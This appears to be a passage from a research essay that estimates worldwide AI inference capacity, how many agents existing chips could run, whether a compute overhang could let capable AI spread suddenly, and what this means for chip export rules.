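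The other 70 to 80% were used for other work. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power, and their AI labs use perhaps half of that. Much of the rest is used to rank videos and advertisements or to serve Google's cloud customers. Other companies run open-weight models, generate images and sound, or use AI for biology and robotics. Nobody can tell from the labs' share how busy these other chips are.

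Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, 4 to 8 million more than were in operation. Epoch AI estimated this gap by assuming a delay of one or two quarters between sale and use, not by counting chips in warehouses. When sales grow this fast, such a delay leaves many chips sold but not yet in use.

The labs are already taking over chips from other users by outbidding them. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 and part of its successor. Colossus 1 is equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, only about 2% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025, but it could have increased Anthropic's own supply by up to 30%. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power, and their supply grows 4-fold per year while the world's grows 3-fold, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about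 80% within five. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts recent growth in spending at 4-fold per year for Anthropic and 3-fold for OpenAI, so only Anthropic matches the assumed rate.

### What each source could add

The gains from diverted chips, idle hours and unused throughput can be compared with ordinary growth in supply. The comparison naturally starts with what OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI deliver to customers, because they run some of the most capable models.

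If the three labs have 20% of the world's AI computing, taking every other chip would increase their computing fivefold. If they have 30%, it would increase 3.3-fold. Taking a fifth of everybody else's chips would add about 50 to 80%. The labs could also divert their own chips from training and research to serving customers. Dean (2025) guessed in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, that a leading lab would use 28% of its computing to serve customers in 2026. On that guess, a lab that stopped all training and research could serve 3.6 times as many requests, but it would have no new models to sell later.

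An operator can gain from filling idle hours only once. Raising load from 45% to 90% doubles output, which equals about seven months of growth at 3.4-fold per year, or nine months at 2.6-fold. A lab that already runs at 80% can increase its output by only an eighth by reaching 90%.

Much larger estimates usually start from Cast AI's 5% utilisation figure for cloud customers, but the average for the whole fleet is likely to be higher. According to Epoch AI's figures, the five largest labs, counting those of Google and Meta, use about 35 to 45% of the computing power in operation. If their chips are busy 60% of the time, the fleet average would be roughly 24 to 30%, even if all other chips were busy only 5% of the time. Raising every chip to 90% would then multiply output by three or four, not by the 18 times implied by a 5% average. Most of that gain would come from chips outside the labs,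 so it overlaps with the gain from diversion, because a company that takes over an idle chip also gains its idle hours.

Epoch AI adjusts its estimates for the gap between real and ideal hardware. Closing that gap would let busy chips do at most 3.3 times as much memory-bound work, or 1.5 times as much compute-bound work. For requests with 8,000 input tokens, perfect hardware and software would raise Epoch AI's worldwide estimate from 20 to 36 billion tokens per second, a factor of 1.8. The large labs already use most of the known methods for improving efficiency, so 1.5 is a reasonable cautious estimate of the gain.

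| Source of extra output for the labs | Cautious | Upper bound | Upper bound as months of growth at 3.4-fold per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that other companies use | × 1.5 | × 5 | 16 |
| The labs' own training and research | × 1 | × 3.6 | 13 |
| Idle hours | × 1.1 | × 2 | 7 |
| Unused throughput | × 1.5 | × 3.3 | 12 |
| Together | × 2.5 | × 120 | 47 |

The upper bound is a physical limit rather than a plausible outcome, because reaching it would leave no AI chips for anyone else, end the development of new models and require perfect use of memory. The cautious values are also rough, but together they equal about nine months of ordinary growth. Diversion accounts for most of the difference between the two totals, and it depends on what chip owners are willing to give up rather than on technical improvements.

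### From tokens to agents

Tokens per second are hard to relate to work, so several researchers have converted computing power into a number of agents. The simplest way is to divide the chips' total tokens per second by the number each agent writes per second. If each agent writes 35 tokens per second without a break, the Blackwell chips (GB200s and GB300s) sold by the end of 2025 could run about 14 million Kimi agents with 128,000 input tokens per request, or 170 million with 25,000.

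Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, looked further ahead and included chips that manufacturers have yet to ship. HBM supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so Li and Bye estimated how many GB300s, or equivalent chips, could be made with the HBM projected to ship from 2025 to 2027. They then multiplied that number by how many agents one such chip can run at once, where an agent is one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code.

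The number of agents the existing chips could run depends mainly on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives 30 to 170 million agents for frontier models as a group and 30 to 60 million for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the most demanding of the five models compared. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The widely quoted figure of nearly 2 billion therefore applies only to a model that needs much less compute per agent, and using a frontier model reduces it by a factor of 11 to 63.

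Li and Bye also convert the number of agents into an equivalent number of workers. An agent that never stops runs 168 hours a week, as many as 4.2 full-time employees work, so even 30 million Fable agents would match the hours of more than 100 million employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The comparison covers only hours, but agents work faster than people at many tasks, fail at others, and spend some of their hours waiting or repeating failed work.

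These totals assume that every chip runs agents. For their revenue estimate, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the computing serves paying customers. That would leave 6 to 12 million Fable 5 agents, working as many hours as 25 to 50 million people. At current prices, they calculate revenue of $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If this estimate is for Fable 5, whose range is about as wide, each agent would cost customers around $440,000 a year, or $50 an hour.

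Customers would have to find enough work worth $50 an hour to keep these agents busy. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold per year, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, which would pay for only 19 to 38% of that supply. Li and Bye therefore consider a glut possible. A reader objects that prices are falling too fast for today's prices to be a good guide to 2027. Lower prices would reduce the revenue from each agent, but would also make more kinds of work worth giving to agents.

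Other estimates vary widely, partly because they count different things. *Does U.S. have enough AI capacity for agents?* reports that the bank Barclays expected a fifth of 16 million AI chips to support 1.5 billion to 22 billion agents. That is 470 to 6,900 agents per chip, which makes sense only if most agents are inactive at any moment. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates that OpenAI alone could run tens of millions of digital workers, but only for a narrow set of tasks.

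### How the AI 2027 forecast compares

Dean made a similar calculation in April 2025, when there was much less data. He expected the world to have the equivalent of 18 million H100s by the end of 2025 and 100 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, which is close to his first figure. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, it will reach about 135 million by the end of 2027, somewhat more than he expected.

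Dean's forecast has far fewer AI workers than Li and Bye's estimate, but they use only about 1% of the world's computing. In the forecast, the leading company runs 300,000 copies of its model as AI researchers in early 2027 and 600,000 by the end of the year. (The summary gives about 1 million for the end of the year, at a slightly higher speed.) These copies use 6% of the company's computing. At the same ratio, all 100 million H100-equivalents could run 60 million copies, well within Li and Bye's range for frontier models. Each of Dean's copies also produces 430 tokens per second, about ten times as many as a typical user of a large model received in 2026.

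Dean reached these speeds by assuming specialised inference chips that use their full memory bandwidth, which real systems don't achieve. His figures for early 2027 also require computation near or above the chips' peak rate. A model with 10 trillion active weights needs 20 trillion operations per token, so 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second need about 1.4 sextillion operations per second. The 400,000 H100-equivalents that Dean assigns to them can do 0.4 sextillion at 16 bits. If 4-bit arithmetic were four times as fast, the copies would still need 86% of the peak rate, more than the 65% that Epoch AI found for compute-bound work. The forecast for the end of 2027 avoids this problem because Dean expects the model to shrink to 2 trillion weights.

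## Would cheaper inference make capable AI spread suddenly or gradually?

If the world's chips can run tens of millions of agents, a much better model could in principle appear in tens of millions of copies within days of its release. This is the overhang argument, which AI Impacts set out in its basic form in 2018. It needs four premises:

- Enough hardware for many copies of the new system already exists.
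- The system can run on that hardware at once.
- Each copy needs only a small part of it.
- Whoever has the system can get hold of the hardware.

In 2026, these premises were only partly true of large language models. The hardware existed, but most of it was already in use. Before OpenAI or Anthropic can run a new model, they have to take chips from older models, training or other companies. New models also seldom run well until engineers have tuned the serving software for weeks or months. The most capable models need the most computing per copy, so the same chips can run far fewer copies of them.

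A sudden change still happens when a lab replaces a model with a better one of the same size. The number of copies stays the same, but they all become more capable within days.

After that, the number of copies at a given level of ability grows as companies add chips and find better algorithms. In the year to mid-2026, chip capacity grew 2.6-fold measured by arithmetic and 4.6-fold measured by the number of agents. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about 3 per year to algorithms. Multiplying the two gives 8 to 14 times as many copies each year. A lab that could run only 10,000 copies of a new system would reach 10 million in about three years, or sooner if it took over other companies' chips. This growth is very fast, but slower than the overnight jump in the original argument.

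### An overhang that developers have already used

In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, Steve Newman argues that AI grew so fast because of an earlier overhang, which is now running out. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, factories made close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to new designs. Digital text for training was plentiful, and most office work already took place on computers. Newman compares this to the 1990s, when the web spread quickly because many people already had computers, modems and telephone lines.

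This overhang consisted mainly of factories that could switch to making AI chips, not finished chips waiting for software. Newman writes that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, but he also says that it doubles every seven months, which would make the growth only about 170-fold by May 2026. The lower figure is much closer to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3-fold growth per year.

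Newman's main point doesn't depend on the exact factor. He cites a forecast that AI will use more than half of the world's memory-chip (DRAM) production in 2026 and 69% in 2027. If AI then took all the rest, its supply would grow by only another 45%. AI chips already take almost all HBM. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's method of joining processors and HBM in one package, but only about 12% of the advanced capacity for making processors. So Newman is right about memory and packaging, but processor factories could still shift a lot of production to AI.

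A shortage of chips rules out an overhang of idle hardware, but chips already in use can still be switched to other work. In October 2026, renting an H100 cost about $3 an hour. If a new system could do work worth $50 an hour on a single H100, the system's owner could outbid most current users, although multi-year contracts would delay the switch.

### A new kind of AI on old chips

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects something like this. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never reach human-level intelligence and that somebody will eventually find a very different method that needs far less computing power.

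Byrnes infers from the human brain that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet. The cortex is a fairly uniform learning system, and the instructions for building the brain have to fit into a small genome. Evolution had little time to change those instructions after humans and chimpanzees separated, yet people used the same brain design to invent farming, computers and rockets.

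He guesses, from his views on what the brain computes, that one gaming GPU could run an AI with human ability at human speed, and even train it from scratch. Training it would take a thousandth of the computing that developers used to train language models in 2022. He also expects very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, between the first impressive results and superintelligence. That transition could take two years at most, and possibly less than a week.

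Byrnes believes that there would then be enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. This follows from his guess about the gaming GPU. At the production rate Newman gives, factories make 300 million GPUs in three years, though many are probably weaker than the one Byrnes has in mind. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could run at least another 20 million copies. If each copy needed 100 H100s instead, those chips could run only 200,000. The size of the overhang depends almost entirely on how much computing each copy needs, which is the part of his argument with the least evidence.

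One objection is that a method with so much potential would be useful long before it reached human level. Investors would notice, companies would buy chips for it, and its use of the hardware would grow gradually. Byrnes replies that if a method doesn't start by imitating human writing, it has to learn almost everything before it can compete with language models. He compares it to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that took a lot of work to match a skilled human but very little more to become far better.

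Another objection is that a large lab is more likely to find a better method first if language models help with the search. The lab would already control millions of chips, so capable AI would spread faster. Byrnes expects language models to remain ordinary research tools, comparable to a programming library. But Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

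The new method might also need different hardware. GPUs are efficient when they apply the same operation to large blocks of numbers, so a method with many small, irregular steps could leave most of their circuits idle. However, engineers originally designed GPUs for graphics, and programmers have since adapted many other kinds of calculation to them.

A poor match between a new method and existing chips would reduce the overhang but might not remove it. If a method needed a thousandth of the usual computing but ran on GPUs at only 1% of normal efficiency, it would still be ten times as efficient overall. But programmers might need months or years to adapt it. Very specialised chips, such as Taalas' hard-wired one, would be useless for it. The more of these chips companies buy, the less hardware they can switch to a new kind of AI.

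### Other technologies after a pause

A related worry is that an overhang could build up if governments paused AI development. Chips would keep improving, and developers could use them all at once when the pause ended.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked for overhang in several hundred graphs of progress, including 135 entries in a database of costs and production and 21 historical case studies. It found no good example of steady progress, then a pause with an outside cause, then rapid catching up thanks to better components.

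The closest example was the land speed record. Because of the Second World War, nobody set a new record between 1939 and 1947. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds then rose extremely fast for two years, though they didn't quite reach the level predicted by the pre-war trend. Bandwidth in optical cables also stalled and then caught up, but the delay was technical, because the next generation of cables needed three improvements at the same time.

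AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. For example, biologists stopped experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and when they resumed a year later they had to follow strict guidelines. Investors and skilled workers also leave a field during a ban. And a ban on a technology reduces demand for its components, so they improve more slowly. This effect should be larger for AI, which uses most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), than for fast cars, which account for almost none of the market for jet engines.

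A reader objected in a comment under the study that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, while AI may depend mainly on computing, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. Few technologies have gone through a long pause with an outside cause and then returned completely to normal, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that an overhang would not occur.

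A ban on training alone is more likely to create an overhang than a ban on AI as a whole. If a government stopped all development and use of AI, orders for AI chips would collapse, but if it stopped only the training of new models, companies would still buy chips to run the existing ones. At 2.6-fold growth per year, labs would have almost seven times as much computing after two years, and could switch much of it to training when the pause ended. AI Impacts concludes that an overhang after a pause is possible, but that progress would more likely resume at the old speed or more slowly.

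### What can arrive in days and what takes years

The times for buying and building in this table come from Epoch AI, based on data up to mid-2025. The others are rough estimates based on the cases of software updates, scheduling and chip design described above.

| Change | Time until it adds output |
|---|---|
| Replacing a model on the same chips | Hours or days |
| Installing faster serving software | Days or weeks |
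| Moving work into quiet hours | Weeks or months |
| Taking over another company's running site | About a month |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| Adding equipment to a chip factory | About 2 years |
| Designing a new chip | 2–3 years |
| Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

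Some data centres are built much faster or slower than usual. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site will probably take four to five years. Software improvements also reach some operators sooner than others. A large developer can update its whole fleet within weeks, but a company with a few GPUs of its own may keep an old serving engine for years.

Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a lab's computing adds about a year to these lead times, so it expected the first trillion-dollar cluster around 2035 rather than 2030. Spending has not slowed so far. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. But chip production had become "a binding constraint", according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

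TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips. *TSMC, Samsung und Intel* (Rißka, 2026) reports that the company told shareholders in June 2026 that it would probably be unable to meet demand for years. Samsung and Intel could not fill the gap because they had not expanded enough. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's two most advanced processes and its CoWoS packaging were still short of capacity in the third quarter.

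Packaging shows how far expansion can go. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. According to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, the industry expects at least 200,000 in 2027, although the necessary machines take seven to nine months or more to arrive. These figures imply growth of about 40 to 50% a year.

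The computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold per year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. To maintain that pace with TSMC's packaging alone, designers would have to get 1.6 to 1.8 times as much computing power from each wafer every year. Some are turning to Intel and other packaging companies, which would ease the packaging limit a little.

Buyers also need power and money. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as the state of New York, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The same page reports that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow or use savings to keep increasing it. Epoch AI calculates that total investment would have to more than double every year, starting from about $1 trillion, for the labs' computing to keep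 growing 4-fold per year once they use most of the world's chips.

New chips will therefore arrive gradually under almost any assumption. A sudden increase in capable AI can come only from better methods or from reassigning existing chips to different work.

### When lower prices increase spending

Faster software can also leave chips idle, depending on how customers respond to lower prices. Suppose an update doubles each chip's output and the operator halves its prices. If customers then buy 50% more, they spend a quarter less and the operator needs a quarter fewer chips. If they buy three times as much, both their spending and the number of chips needed rise by 50%.

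Economists describe this response with the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If e stays constant:

new spending ÷ old spending = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − e)

A fall in price raises spending if the elasticity, e, is greater than 1. If the price fell 13-fold, for example, an elasticity of 0.5 would raise use 3.6-fold and cut spending by 72%. An elasticity of 1.5 would raise use 47-fold and spending 3.6-fold.

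It is hard to measure e for AI because prices, abilities and the number of customers change at the same time. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while the price of any given ability was falling. But many customers were paying for abilities that earlier models didn't have. Newman, who pays $400 a month for two subscriptions, expects the same abilities to cost $20 a month a year later, but he thinks he will probably spend more anyway because he will want the newest ones.

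The elasticity probably also differs between uses. People can read only so much text, so lower prices should eventually stop increasing chatbot use. Agents' use of inference isn't limited by how much people can read, because they can test ten versions of a program even when one would be enough.

During a shortage, lower costs may not reduce prices, because an operator that already turns customers away can keep its price and use the extra capacity to serve more of them. Epoch AI expects prices for the largest models to rise in a shortage and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Efficiency gains would still help these users, because small models improve quickly.

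If demand is highly elastic, customers soon fill any spare capacity, often with work that is worth little to them. A company with a more valuable use for the chips could easily outbid them, so cheap inference can remove idle hours and still leave a lot of computing capacity available for a better AI system.

### Consequences for policy

Governments often judge AI hardware by its peak arithmetic performance, which works reasonably well for training. For inference, this measure can greatly understate growth in capacity, because the number of agents the world's chips can run has grown much faster than their arithmetic performance. It also leaves out gains from better serving software, which don't change the number of chips.

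American export rules use total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The rules for China are more lenient towards chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6.5 terabytes per second of DRAM bandwidth. The bandwidth limit applies to HBM, which is a kind of DRAM, but not to SRAM. The following scores are calculated from the chips' specifications.

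| Chip | Total processing performance | DRAM bandwidth (TB/s) | Below both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 3.4 | Yes |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 8 | No |
| Decode chip designed by Zhang and colleagues | 8,640 | 3.4 | Yes |
| Groq 3 | 9,600 | No HBM | Yes |

The decode chip has little more than half the H100's score, but in simulations it generated text 97% as fast. The Groq 3 also scores lower than an H100, although it reads its SRAM 44 times as fast as an H100 reads its HBM. The two numbers are therefore a poor guide to how fast each chip can run a finished model, though exporters may still need a licence for all of them. The bandwidth limit covers HBM chips that are good at decode, but not chips that keep the weights in SRAM.

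Exporters of the H200 must also show that sales to China won't reduce the chip-making capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. This is difficult while HBM and packaging are scarce, because every H200 uses both. Exporters could find it easier to show this for the Groq 3, which has no HBM and is made by Samsung. CNAS argues that the shortage gives the United States more influence and more reason to direct chips to their most valuable uses, but also warns that rising prices could leave scientists without access.

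Some specialists in compute policy therefore want to model GPUs, SRAM chips and other types of chip separately, rather than use a single trend for all of them. For each type, they would track the design, the manufacturing process and the output that operators actually get. This could warn governments if, for example, a new kind of memory was about to make one type of chip much more useful.

The output of installed chips is the hardest part to track, because large developers keep it secret and new software can change it within weeks. An export rule needs a number that officials can check before a sale, and nobody can predict software improvements from a specification sheet. A more complicated formula might also give manufacturers more ways to design around it. GPUs and similar chips will probably dominate for the next few years, so a simple trend may be accurate enough. A reasonable compromise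 would be to keep arithmetic thresholds for training and add a measure of inference capacity, such as Epoch AI's index, updated as new benchmarks appear.

Byrnes makes the more basic objection that if one gaming GPU is enough to train a human-level AI, tens of thousands of groups could do it, and knowing where every large data centre is would help only slightly. Better tracking would still help people follow the growth of language models, but it would give little warning of the kind of AI that could spread most suddenly.
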